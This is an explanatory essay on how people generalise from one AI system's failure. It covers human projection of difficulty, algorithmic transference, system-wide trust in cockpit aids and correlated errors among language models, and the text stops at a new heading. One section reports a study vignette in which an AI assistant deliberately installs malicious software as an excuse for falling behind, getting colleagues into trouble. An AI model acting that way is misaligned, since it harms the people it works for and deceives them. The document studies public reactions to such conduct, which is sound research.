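Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, explain why a failure on a basic question might affect beliefs so widely. In their *ability model*, people assume that a system has a single level of ability and that each task has a difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. In the model, a strong performer's advantage over a weak one, measured as the ratio of their success rates, also never shrinks as tasks get harder. Examiners use models of this kind to estimate students' proficiency from standardised tests.

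One common version is the logistic formula, in which the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)). Suppose a system's ability is either 0 or 2, and it attempts either an easy task of difficulty −1 or a hard one of difficulty 2.

| Task | Chance of failing if ability is 0 | Chance of failing if ability is 2 | A failure favours low ability by | A success favours high ability by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
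| Easy (−1) | 26.9% | 4.7% | 5.7 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| Hard (2) | 88.1% | 50.0% | 1.8 to 1 | 4.2 to 1 |

A system of either ability will often fail the hard task, so failing it is weak evidence of low ability. Failing the easy task is stronger evidence, because even the weaker system usually passes it. If both abilities were equally probable beforehand, failing the easy task makes low ability 85% probable, and failing the hard task makes it 64% probable. The chance of success on a third task, with a difficulty of 1, falls from 50% to 34% after a failure on the easy task, but only to 44% after a failure on the hard one.

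This reasoning is sound if people judge correctly how hard tasks are for the system. But people often don't know which tasks are hard for a machine, so they may judge by what is hard for humans instead. Dreyfuss and Raux call this *human projection*. In their formula, the difficulty a person perceives is λ × (difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the machine), where λ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the person projects.

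Suppose a task has a difficulty of −1 for people but 2 for the system. Someone who fully projects human difficulty onto the system will treat a failure as favouring low ability by 5.7 to 1, when the correct ratio is 1.8 to 1. Someone who projects halfway will assume a difficulty of 0.5 and get a ratio of 3.4 to 1.

To test whether people do this, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and defined each question's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. The version of ChatGPT available in August 2023 answered 82% of the questions correctly, against 67% for the average person. Its mistakes were unrelated to how hard people found the questions. It got roughly a fifth of the easy ones wrong and roughly a fifth of the hard ones.

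The 911 people who predicted ChatGPT's results gave it about a 90% chance of answering the easiest questions correctly and about a 65% chance on the hardest. They overestimated its accuracy on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones.

The researchers then showed each participant how ChatGPT had done on one question and asked them to reconsider their prediction for a different, hard one. As the ability model predicts, participants' belief that ChatGPT would answer correctly fell further after it failed an easy question than after it failed a hard one, but the effect was modest. In this part, the share of people who answered incorrectly was about 68 percentage points higher for the hard questions than for the easy ones. The researchers' regression implies that this gap changed belief by about 5 points, compared with about 11 points when participants were predicting another person's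 results.

Successes had a larger effect than failures. The regression implies that a success on one of the hardest questions raised belief in ChatGPT about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. People may therefore be more likely to overgeneralise from an impressive success than from a silly mistake.

### Using a system for everything or nothing

Dreyfuss and Raux prove that a person who projects completely, believing in a single level of ability, will never settle on using a system for some tasks and not others. If the system beats humans at one kind of task, the person concludes that it is more able than humans and must therefore beat humans at the other kind too.

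Refusing to use the system at all is always stable, because the person never sees a result that could change their mind. This could help explain why algorithm aversion lasts. The benefits office could regain some trust in its program over several quiet periods, but only because the program was still running.

In one experiment, the AI solved 66% of both easy and hard mathematics questions, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. Participants chose between a person and the AI 60 times and learned after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. They then decided who would answer ten new questions of each kind. Giving the easy questions to people and the hard ones to the AI would produce 14.4 right answers on average, compared with 13.2 for giving all twenty to the AI and 10.1 for giving all twenty to people.

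Dreyfuss and Raux introduced the AI to some participants as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Others saw only a "black box". Of those shown Morgan, 34% gave it every question, compared with 15% of those shown the black box. The best choice was made by 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black box group. Dreyfuss and Raux think making an AI seem human leads people to expect it to fail where humans fail.

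Only 117 people took part in this version. An earlier sample of 309 showed the same difference in how many people gave the AI everything, but the black box did not lead more of them to the best choice. The researchers found that many had misjudged which set of questions was harder for people, so they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample. The misjudgement is a plausible explanation for the earlier result, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing that result, and the improvement in people's choices needs another test.

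The experiment also gives a rough idea of how many right answers each mistake loses. Trusting the AI with everything lost 1.2 out of 14.4, while rejecting it completely would have lost 4.3. Trusting too widely was much less harmful than giving up, though this follows from the success rates the researchers chose.

Kelly and colleagues tested more directly whether people assume a single ability across topics. Their trivia questions covered art history, video games, cities and mathematics. A statistical model with a separate perceived ability for each topic fitted the workers' estimates better than a model with only one, so people notice strengths and weaknesses. But even after seeing an AI's scores, the workers expected its abilities to be much more closely correlated than another person's, although the actual correlations were similar.

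This assumption led the workers to generalise too far from poor results. After the first round with the less accurate AI partners, they lowered their estimates by a similar amount in all four topics. In mathematics and video games, their first estimates had already been too low on average, so the change made them less accurate.

These findings seem to conflict with Vafa and colleagues' result that most answers change no other beliefs, but respondents in that survey saw only one answer to one question, often unrelated to the beliefs being measured. Kelly's workers saw a single partner's scores on successive sets of questions. A person could reasonably ignore one wrong answer about art when predicting how well a system does mathematics, and still lose some confidence in its mathematics after it gets half the questions on an art quiz wrong.

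### Strange mistakes and ordinary ones

A mistake can also seem worse because no person would make it. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions on a parenting website. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to put the seat is no help, but a person might misunderstand the question in the same way. Advice on the best baby food is just as useless and much stranger, because a person would be unlikely to make that mistake.

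The researchers found pairs of real answers like these, which parents had rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable. They showed the more reasonable mistakes to 451 current or expecting parents and the stranger ones to 454. The strange mistakes reduced parents' belief in the chatbot's performance by 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. When offered a link to either the chatbot or parenting articles, 39% of the parents who had seen strange mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who had seen reasonable ones. Only about 6 parents (1.3%) in the strange-mistake group went on to use it, compared with about 15 (3.3%) in the other group.

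Dreyfuss and Raux regard this as an overreaction, since Dewey was highly accurate overall. That accuracy is good evidence that the parents became too pessimistic about Dewey, but it doesn't show how much a strange mistake should count when someone knows nothing else about a chatbot. If worse chatbots make more strange mistakes, the parents' reasoning was sensible and Dewey was an exception.

Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, found a smaller penalty for implausible mistakes. Müller showed 33 participants sequences of images of people near railway tracks. Red highlights marked the people an AI had supposedly detected, though Müller had made the highlights by hand. Participants rated perfect detection at 95 out of 100. The rating fell to 66 when the highlights left out someone hard to see, and to 54 when they left out someone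 in plain sight. Missing someone hard to see therefore lowered the rating by 29 points, and missing someone obvious lowered it by only 12 more.

The missed person's position mattered more than either. When the person was hard to see, missing them on the tracks right in front of the train brought the rating down to 36, while missing them far away and clear of the tracks left it at 82. Müller had told participants the AI could not judge danger, yet their ratings make much more sense as judgements of whether the train is safe than of how well the detector sees.

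Participants also rated each image separately, and the average of those ratings was higher than their rating for the whole sequence. When the detector missed people in plain sight, the average was 69 and the rating for the sequence was 54. A few bad images seem to have lowered participants' judgement of the rest. But they were rating what they had already seen, so the study is only indirect evidence of how they would expect the detector to perform elsewhere.

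### An experiment that found no extra penalty

Anthis and colleagues expected people to rely less on an AI tool after errors on easy tasks than after errors on hard ones. They showed 577 American adults the tool's ten attempts to draw diagrams of connected boxes from written descriptions. They planted one, three or five errors, either in the simplest diagrams or in the most complex.

Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success. The computer drew a random price for each task, and participants paid that price if they had bid at least as much. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them.

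More errors lowered the average bid, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. People who saw errors on easy tasks bid $0.23 on average and those who saw errors on hard tasks bid $0.25, but chance could easily explain this difference (p = 0.161).

The experiment could have missed a small penalty. The researchers had planned their sample to detect a difference of about 5 cents, but even two extra errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents. Bids may also be an insensitive measure of belief. Seeing five errors instead of one lowered them by 6 cents. If they had depended only on the success rate that participants saw, they should have fallen by 20 cents, because the chance of winning 50 cents fell by 40 percentage points. Participants had to write their own prompts for the new diagrams, and some may have bid low because they doubted their own skill. When participants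 rated AI's usefulness before and after the task, errors on easy diagrams did reduce their ratings significantly more than errors on hard ones (p = 0.036).

The two studies also gave people different amounts of information. In Dreyfuss and Raux's test of beliefs, participants saw one result and had to guess the rest, so their guesses could depend heavily on what they assumed about difficulty. Anthis and colleagues showed ten results, in order of difficulty, and then a summary. Someone who has watched a tool fail at simple diagrams and succeed at complex ones can see the pattern and doesn't need to infer a general ability.

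The choice of later tasks could also matter. Anthis and colleagues averaged bids over easy, medium and hard diagrams. If participants expected the tool to keep failing on the kind of diagram it had already failed on, errors on easy diagrams would lower bids on easy ones and errors on hard diagrams would lower bids on hard ones. The averages could then be almost equal even though people had drawn different lessons from the two kinds of error.

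Another possibility is that people are learning that AI systems can be uneven. In an exploratory analysis, participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid significantly less after five easy errors than after five hard ones, while those who followed the subject more closely did not. If this result holds up, human projection may be strongest among people who are new to these systems. The simplest reading of both studies is probably that people lower their opinion of a system more when it fails at something easy, but the effect is modest and may not change what they do when they can see the pattern of errors for themselves.

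### When human difficulty is a fair guide

People can reasonably infer a system's weaknesses from what they find hard themselves if the system fails more often at those things. This is true in some kinds of work. Müller notes that poor light, blur, distance and partly hidden objects cause trouble for computer vision, and they cause trouble for people too. Missing someone in clear view on a bright day is therefore probably a worse sign about a detector than missing someone in fog. But image systems also sometimes make mistakes that puzzle everyone.

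In school mathematics, the 2023 version of ChatGPT showed no relationship between how hard people find a question and how often the model gets it wrong. This result covers one model and one kind of question, and Dreyfuss and Raux do not present it as a description of newer models. In 2026, Anthis and colleagues still described AI abilities as a "jagged frontier", where models can summarise huge amounts of text but fail to count the letters in a word. Their examples come from research published in 2023 and 2024, so newer models may have overcome those weaknesses. Neither study measured how well human difficulty predicts the failures of the latest models, and this probably varies between models and between kinds of work.

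A failure on an easy question is evidence about whether a system's errors follow human difficulty. Suppose a manager is 80% sure that they do, and that such a system would fail a very easy question only 2% of the time. If the errors are instead unrelated to human difficulty and the system fails 18% of all questions, it would fail the easy one 18% of the time. The failure is therefore nine times as likely if the errors are unrelated, and the manager should now be only 31% sure that they follow human difficulty.

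The manager then has less reason to conclude that the system is weak at everything, and more reason to stop assuming that easy tasks are safe to leave to it. This general principle is about the manager's own estimates, but it is easy to mistake for a judgment of the system.

Any clerk could have read the "2+" on the woman's form. A program that can't interpret it may still do the complicated arithmetic of an award flawlessly, but a manager who assumes that the same tasks are easy or hard for programs as for people might conclude that it never could. Before a launch, it is just as tempting to infer that a program that handles complicated awards will certainly be able to read a form.

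To check whether its system makes more mistakes on cases that people find hard, an office can test 100 easy cases and 100 hard ones. ChatGPT in 2023 would have failed about 18 of each. A system that failed 2 of the easy cases and 34 of the hard ones would have the same overall error rate, but how hard people find a case would be a good predictor of the system's mistakes.

Staff also need the result in a form they can use. Anthis and colleagues point out that people rely on calculators without hesitation because everyone knows what to expect from one, even though it is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at conversation. Kelly and colleagues found that workers who received their partner's score after every set still had not learned its strengths and weaknesses after 16 sets. They suggest introducing people to a system before they work with it. For the benefits office, this could be one page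 listing the kinds of entry the program reads badly.

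## From one system's failure to other systems

News of a failure also reaches people who run or depend on other systems. Suppose a neighbouring state uses software to set hours of home care, and a newspaper there reports on the woman whose "2+" became 0. Her case is evidence about the neighbouring state's program only if the two programs have something in common, and most readers won't know whether they do.

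### Algorithms seem more alike than people

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) report 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, of how far people generalise one system's failure to other systems. In the first, 205 online workers read a news article about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the cut, others that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, working for the state of Kentucky was to get such calculations wrong, on a scale from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

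The gap was similar in a sample of 300 that matched the American population (4.81 against 4.30) and among 202 people who worked or had trained in computing (5.30 against 4.78). Longoni and colleagues use the term *algorithmic transference* for this tendency to generalise more from one algorithm to another than from one person to another.

Their explanation comes from social psychology. People tend to see their own group as varied and other groups as much alike, and they treat algorithms as another group. In the second study, 502 people read about a failure in Michigan and predicted what would happen in Arkansas. They also rated how similar the algorithms, or the people, doing this work across the country probably were. Algorithms scored 5.60 out of 7 for similarity, and people 4.46. Predicted failure was 0.67 points higher for algorithms than for people. A mediation analysis, which estimates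 how much of an effect runs through a third variable, attributed about 0.48 points of that gap to perceived similarity. Participants' knowledge of AI, measured by a 16-question test, made no difference to the effect.

However, participants rated similarity only after making their predictions, so someone who had just predicted that a second algorithm would fail might have called the two alike to be consistent. The third study is better evidence because the researchers directly changed participants' belief about similarity. They told some of the 403 participants that states use different contractors, so the algorithms have very little in common. As the researchers had predicted, this removed the effect. Without the message, the ratings were 5.28 for the algorithm and 4.39 for the person. With it, they were 4.64 and 4.45, a difference that chance could easily explain.

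Longoni and colleagues argue that a general dislike of algorithms would have persisted despite the message. That is a fair point, but the message also said that the algorithms would be hard to group together at all, and some participants may have taken this as a hint about the answer. In the fourth study, the gap between algorithms and people was reliable only among participants who scored above about 3.2 out of 5 for discomfort with new technology, so attitudes to technology seem to matter as well as beliefs about similarity.

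In the fifth study, 304 people read about a failure in Michigan and then judged a similar scheme in Ohio. They rated an algorithm working alone at 5.39, a person at 4.60, and an algorithm assisting a person who made the final decision at 4.30. Longoni and colleagues conclude that human oversight eliminates transference. But participants were rating the final decision, so they could have thought Ohio's algorithm was just as bad as Michigan's and expected the person to correct it. An override like the one the Australian Ombudsman recommended might therefore reassure the public even if officials never use it to catch a mistake.

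Three more studies tested whether people would still apply for help from an agency that used an algorithm. Participants who had read about an algorithm's failure said they were less likely to apply than those who had read about a person's. On a scale where 7 meant "unlikely to apply", a national sample of 299 averaged 3.15 for disability benefits after reading about the algorithm's failure and 2.63 after reading about the person's. Among 201 people who were pregnant or had young children, the averages for family benefits were 3.97 and 2.93. This reluctance could do harm if it carried over to people in need, though participants were only imagining that they needed the money. In both cases, the prediction that the second algorithm would make mistakes explained less than a third of the difference. Much of the rest may be reluctance to let a program decide at all.

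### Whether people overgeneralise

The studies don't establish how far people ought to generalise from failures of government AI, so they can't support the claim in the article's subtitle that people "overgeneralize" them.

None of the studies in the article included a group that read about no failure. If participants already thought algorithms were half a point more error-prone than people, the first study could have produced the same averages even if they learned nothing from the story about Dobbs. In some later studies, the researchers tried to address this by telling participants that 35 to 40% of benefit calculations are inaccurate. But that figure covered all calculations, so participants could still assume that algorithms did worse than average and people did better.

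A rating of 5.32 on a seven-point scale is also not a probability, so nobody can compare it with the right answer, which depends on how much the two systems share. Let *s* be the chance that the second program shares the cause of the first one's failure, and *b* the chance that it has a similar fault for some other reason. After the first failure, the chance that the second program has the fault is s + (1 − s) × b. If *b* is 5%, this is about 7% when *s* is 2%, 24% when *s* is 20%, and 53% when *s* is 50%.

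The same formula works for two nurses if *s* is the chance that they learned a mistake from the same manual. If two states are more likely to share software than two nurses are to share a bad habit, people should generalise further from programs than from nurses, so finding that they do is not enough to show an error. The participants in these studies reasoned much as people did about the imaginary tribe, where one member was good evidence about a trait that hardly varied. The participants were wrong only if algorithms vary more than they thought.

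Longoni and colleagues believe that people overgeneralise from one system's failure to others, because agencies hire various contractors or build their systems in-house, so the systems are unlikely to be alike. This is a reasonable argument for formulas that each state commissions separately, but the researchers didn't compare any systems. Two states could hire the same contractor, or two contractors could build on the same data.

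### When one AI behaves badly

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, studied misconduct instead of mistakes. They use *moral spillover* to mean the extension of people's moral attitude to one individual to others. In their first experiment, 720 people read about either a chatbot assistant or a human personal assistant. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software on a company computer to have an excuse for falling behind, and colleagues got into trouble. In the other, the assistant followed the usual procedure to install ordinary software. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to do various immoral things, and how likely all assistants of that kind were to do them.

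In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant was called Ezal and was either an AI or a human. This time participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. The table gives the average ratings for immoral behaviour, first from people who read the harmless version, then from people who read about the sabotage.

| Experiment | Assistant | Rating of the assistant | Rating of the group |
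|---|---|---|---|
| First | Chatbot | 2.63 → 4.53 | All chatbot assistants: 2.74 → 3.93 |
| First | Human | 2.67 → 5.30 | All human assistants: 2.67 → 3.49 |
| Second | AI called Ezal | 2.38 → 5.17 | AIs in general: 2.51 → 3.61 |
| Second | Human called Ezal | 2.70 → 5.58 | Humans in general: 4.05 → 4.15 |

In the first experiment, one assistant's sabotage damaged the reputation of the whole group, whether the assistants were chatbots or humans. The effect was larger for chatbots (1.19 points against 0.82), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). In the second experiment, the sabotage made people think worse of AIs in general but hardly changed their view of humans in general. People also became less inclined to think that AIs deserved to be treated well, with an average rating of 4.28 after the harmless version and 3.65 after the sabotage.

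Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as much alike and humans as varied, but they didn't test this explanation. Between the experiments, they also gave the assistant a name, widened the group, and asked everyone to rate both AIs and humans. Any of these changes could have stopped the spread among humans. Widening the group seems the most likely cause, since a personal assistant's dishonesty is some evidence about personal assistants but very little about humanity.

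People who read the harmless version rated humans in general at 4.05 for likelihood of immoral behaviour and AIs in general at 2.51. People already know that some employees sabotage their employers, so one more case adds almost nothing. An AI that does so is more surprising, so it should change beliefs more. Participants who read about the sabotage still thought AIs in general less likely to behave immorally (3.61) than humans in general (4.15), so the "double standard" applies only to how much their opinions of the two groups fell.

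Both experiments used the same story. The researchers excluded about a sixth of the recruits from the first and a fifth from the second, mostly for incomplete answers or failed attention and comprehension checks. It is hard to know how well the results would carry over to an AI that made an honest mistake, or to people who use several AI systems every day.

### Several aids in one cockpit

The participants in those studies knew only what kind of thing the other systems were. Pilots and plant operators, by contrast, often use several automated aids at once and can watch how each performs. Their trust may be *component-specific*, meaning that they judge each aid on its own record, or *system-wide*, meaning that they treat the aids as a unit, so a failure in one lowers their trust in all of them.

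Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, asked 36 people to fly a simulated drone while monitoring two gauges, each with an automated aid. The aids differed in reliability, with levels of 100%, 85% and 75% according to Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* Keller and Rice concluded that participants seemed to form one estimate of reliability for the whole system rather than judge each aid separately.

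If one aid is always right and the other is right 75% of the time, a person who averages them will treat both as 87.5% reliable. That person will double-check the good aid more than necessary, because the bad aid's failures have lowered their trust in it, and the bad aid less than necessary, because the good aid's record has raised their trust in it.

With only two gauges, the faulty aid was half of the system. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) used four gauges and gave participants information about the aids and feedback on how they had done. Their performance improved, but they still largely treated the aids as one system. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) used eight gauges, with one aid that was 70% reliable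 and seven that never erred. Distrust still spread to the seven reliable aids, and spread further when the faulty aid gave false alarms than when it missed real failures.

These experiments are better evidence of overgeneralising than the studies of government algorithms. The researchers set the reliability of each aid, so they knew the good ones deserved full trust, and the participants had a chance to see those aids work.

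The case is less clear for airline passengers. Rice and colleagues asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, or the same flight without the failure. Those who imagined the failure had less trust in the masks, and also in the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seat-back video screen. *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* reported an earlier experiment in which trust in the other devices mostly fell nearly as far as trust in the masks. Rice and colleagues found the same pattern with 120 people who imagined a rental car with a faulty low-fuel light. Of the personal characteristics they measured, including age, income and education, only the strength of people's negative feelings about automation failures predicted how far distrust spread.

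Mehta and Rice, in *System Wide Trust*, put the oxygen-mask scenario to 392 people in the United States and India and found that trust also fell in the pilot, the co-pilot, the flight attendants, the maintenance manager and the chief executive. Participants seem to have treated the whole flight as one system, since a belief that machines are all alike can't explain why they lost trust in the pilot. Emotion accounted for part of the effect, but some of the inference is sound. The same airline maintains the masks and the landing gear, so a fault in one is weak evidence about how well it maintains the other, though it is harder to see why a mask failure should lower trust in the flight attendants.

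### When distrust stays put

Some people do keep their trust in one component separate from their trust in others. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, describe John Lee and Neville Moray's experiments from the 1990s with a simulated pasteurisation plant. When one of its three subsystems became unreliable, operators could lose trust in it and still trust the other two. Lopez and colleagues note that only three studies in this field, including Lee and Moray's two, ran over several days, and that these are among the few to find component-specific trust. Experience may therefore teach people to tell components apart, but nobody had tested this directly.

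In *The effectiveness of system-wide trust repair strategies*, Atchley (2023) asked participants to supervise three automated tasks that differed in appearance and function. When the automation for one task, which involved animals, became less reliable, participants lost trust in that task only. This suggests that distrust doesn't spread between dissimilar jobs, which would fit the idea that it spreads through perceived similarity. But Atchley reports that errors in the coding of another task "compromised the findings", so the result needs repeating. A difference in appearance alone probably doesn't stop distrust from spreading. In a 2018 experiment by Molly Kluck and colleagues, it spread among four drones even when they differed in colour, size and wing shape.

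Lopez and colleagues tried giving each component its own voice. They had 82 students use a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Some had one assistant for the whole house and others had one for each room. After 12 trials without mistakes, the living-room lights began to fail 40% of the time, while those in the other three rooms still worked perfectly. With four assistants, trust in the living-room lights fell from 45 to 24 out of 100 and trust in the other rooms barely moved. With a single assistant, trust in the living-room lights fell from 47 to 21, but trust in the other rooms rose from about 46 to about 65.

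The researchers count the single-voice result as system-wide trust because ratings of one component changed along with ratings of the others. But ratings of the other rooms rose, which is the opposite of distrust spreading. Those rooms had never failed, so the students' higher ratings were more accurate than their initial ones. One bad component may have made them notice how good the rest were. The number of voices had no effect on how often students let the app set the lights, so even the gain in component-specific trust was a change in their ratings, not their behaviour.

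Trusting each component separately is not always the better policy. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that is safe only if every subsystem works. An operator there should stop the whole plant when one part becomes unreliable, even if the others are sound. Like ringing every claimant before a cut, this is a broad precaution, and it doesn't imply that the other parts are unreliable.

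### Whether different systems make the same mistakes

The belief that AI systems are alike may be more accurate for language models than for the formulas that states commission. Researchers can test this by giving many models the same questions and checking whether they get the same ones wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

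The vote may have done worse than the best model partly because weaker models took part. But if 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority would be right about 98% of the time, and all 15 would be wrong on fewer than one in 100 million questions. In the Colombian test, they were all wrong on 1.6% of questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It counts only shared mistakes because two very accurate models will agree on most questions by being right. Models from the same developer, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed on wrong answers substantially more often than others. So did more accurate models, which suggests that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve. Another possible reason, noted in the paper, is that some wrong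 answers are closer to the truth, so a good model is more likely to choose them.

Shared errors can also come from flaws in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) covers 37 older models and more than 12,000 questions with ten options each. Every model got the same 160 questions wrong. If the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one on a typical question. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. Flaws in the test caused some of this agreement, so when several systems all contradict the person checking them, the checker may be mistaken.

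This evidence concerns whether two models fail on the same questions. It doesn't show that a model is unreliable because another one is. Two models can each be right 95% of the time and still make nearly all their mistakes on the same questions. If one of them misreads a nurse's note, the other will probably misread it too, but that is no reason to think the other is less accurate overall than its test scores indicate.

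Correlated errors therefore matter most to an organisation that uses one system to check another. Suppose two programs each misread 10% of forms. If their errors are independent, the second will misread 10% of the forms that the first misreads, so it can catch 90% of the first program's mistakes. If *r* is the correlation between their errors, the share that the second also misreads is 0.1 + 0.9 × r. With a correlation of 0.5, that share is 55%, so the second program can catch only 45% of the mistakes, half as many as it could if the errors were independent. A person who misreads more forms than either program might be a better check, as long as they misread different forms.

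### When a broad inference is sound

The manager of the neighbouring state's program can ask what caused the woman's lost hours and whether the same cause exists in her own office. If both states bought the same software, her copy almost certainly contains the line of code that turns unreadable entries into 0, and she should act as though the failure had happened in her own office. If she uses different software from another vendor, the faulty line is little reason to worry about her code. But the first office also made the mistake of relying on an average from past claimants, which doesn't depend on the vendor. If her office ran the same kind of trial, she has the same reason to doubt her software's accuracy for unusual claimants.

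The general principle about trial results can therefore apply more widely than the class-wide rule about handwritten fields, which covers only programs that handle such fields badly. The principle applies to any office that made the same assumption.

The number of vendors can also be misleading. If two contractors build their programs on the same language model, their products may look different and still misread the same notes. Telling people that states use different contractors, and so their algorithms have little in common, removed transference in the third study by Longoni and colleagues, but it would be falsely reassuring here. If the fault is in code that one contractor wrote for itself, though, the shared model is no reason to expect the same fault in the other's product. The manager needs to know which part failed as well as which parts the programs share.

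A system's own record should usually count for more than another system's failure. The participants who lost trust in perfectly reliable gauges had that record and seem to have given it too little weight. The passengers and newspaper readers had no such record, so it was more reasonable for them to rely on their beliefs about similar systems. The same failure can therefore justify a broad conclusion for a member of the public and a narrower one for an engineer who has the test results.

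A good record does not rule out a rare fault, however. If a fault affects one claimant in 500, a random sample of 200 has about a 67% chance of including nobody affected. To check for the fault that hurt the woman, the manager would do better to type "2+" into her own form and see what the program does.

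## Concrete cases and abstract principles in learning

The manager of the neighbouring state's program could learn from the woman's lost hours that "2+" can turn into 0, or that good average results in a trial are a poor guide to how a system will treat unusual claimants. She can picture the "2+" and will probably remember it. The lesson about averages would protect more of her claimants, but only if she draws it from the story, remembers it and recognises the next situation it applies to, which may not involve a nurse or a form.

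In *The Black Swan*, a book about rare events with large effects that nobody predicted, Taleb (2007) claims that people learn facts and not rules. He argues that after the attacks of September 11th 2001, people learned to avoid tall buildings and a certain kind of terrorist, but did not learn that some events lie largely outside what anyone can predict. He also argues that people do not learn rules about their own learning, such as the rule that they tend not to learn rules.

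Taleb (2004) had made a similar argument in *Learning to Expect the Unexpected*, while a national commission was investigating the September 11 attacks. He wrote that a man who narrowly escapes a tiger in a cave learns to avoid that cave, which works well for dangers that repeat. He accused the commission of "excessive and naïve specificity" because it concentrated on the details of an attack that was unlikely to happen again in the same form.

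People do learn rules. Research reviewed in Catrambone and Holyoak's *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer* (1989) suggests that students who study the rules of statistics or algebra together with examples often apply them to new problems without prompting. But the manager has only one story and no course on trial averages, and it is much less certain that people draw general rules from single stories, or use them afterwards.

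### The Maginot Line

Taleb's main example is the Maginot Line, the forts that France built along its eastern border in the 1930s. In his account, the French put a wall along the route of the previous German invasion, and Hitler went around it almost effortlessly. Taleb writes that the French had studied history well but had learned from it "with too much precision".

Historians dispute most of this. The German armies of 1914 came through Belgium, while the line mainly covered France's border with Germany. The National Interest's *Your History Book Is Wrong* explains that the forts let France hold that border with second-rate troops and concentrate its best armies further north to meet a German attack along the 1914 route.

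The Maginot Line also did much of what its builders wanted. It covered the French mobilisation in 1939 and blocked the easiest routes to Paris, Alsace and Nice, according to History Today's *‘The Maginot Line’ by Kevin Passmore review*. Kang Jie Ng points out in *The Twenty Years Armistice and the "Mechanical Force"* that France relied on conscripts, who needed time to assemble. Ng puts the line's cost at about 5.3 billion francs, which was modest compared with the 65 billion that France set aside in 1939 for rearmament over the next few years.

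France lost the 1940 campaign away from the Maginot Line. In *What Was The Maginot Line?* (2025), the historian Kevin Passmore describes how the French commander, Maurice Gamelin, sent the best Allied forces into Belgium and the Netherlands that May. The main German attack came further south, through the Ardennes forest, where the high command thought the trees and the River Meuse would protect France. Ng thinks the decision to leave this sector to some of the weakest French divisions probably contributed more to France's defeat than any other. Passmore also rejects the idea of a "Maginot mentality", since the advance into Belgium owed much to officers who disliked purely defensive plans.

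The French may still have learned too precise a lesson, though not in the way Taleb describes. They expected the Germans to come through Belgium again and sent their mobile army to meet them there. This was reasonable, because the Germans had originally planned to do roughly that. The forts did distort some decisions. Ng reports that the army moved heavy tanks away from Sedan, near where the Germans really broke through, to relieve a fort that the Germans had attacked as a diversion. But historians who know how a war ended can argue for a long time about what its generals had learned. Psychologists can instead give people a lesson, check that they remember it, and count how many use it.

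### Remembering a solution without using it

*Transfer* is the use of something learned in one situation in a different one. Gick and Holyoak studied it in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980) with a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they add up to a strong dose only where they meet. Without help, about one student in ten thinks of it.

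Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road will explode under a large force but not under a small group. The general divides his army, sends a small group down each road, and has them all arrive together.

In one experiment, students memorised this story and two unrelated ones, supposedly as a test of recall, and then tried the radiation problem. The researchers told 12 of them that one of the stories might contain a hint, and 11 found the solution. Of the 15 who were not told this, only 3 found the solution, and 12 said it had never occurred to them to use the stories. The two groups remembered the general's story about equally well, recalling on average 32 and 34 of its 43 details.

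These groups are tiny, but the pattern has held up. When Gick and Holyoak removed the two unrelated stories, 43% of students solved the problem without a hint and 76% had solved it by the end. Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* repeated the 1980 experiment and again found that a hint made students significantly more likely to solve the problem.

It also made little difference whether students were already working on the problem when they read the story. Among those who read the story about the general first, 41% solved the radiation problem, compared with about 35% of those who started the problem, read the story and then returned to it. A manager who hears of another state's failure while looking for a fault in her own program may therefore not connect the two.

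The students remembered the solution and could use it once someone pointed to it. This fits a weaker version of Taleb's claim, that people can apply a general idea but often don't notice when it applies. Gick and Holyoak suspected that the recall task was part of the cause, because it made students store the story in so much detail, including the fortress and the mines, that they didn't see its resemblance to the tumour problem. Someone who reads an accident report to remember what happened may store it in the same way.

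### Comparing two cases

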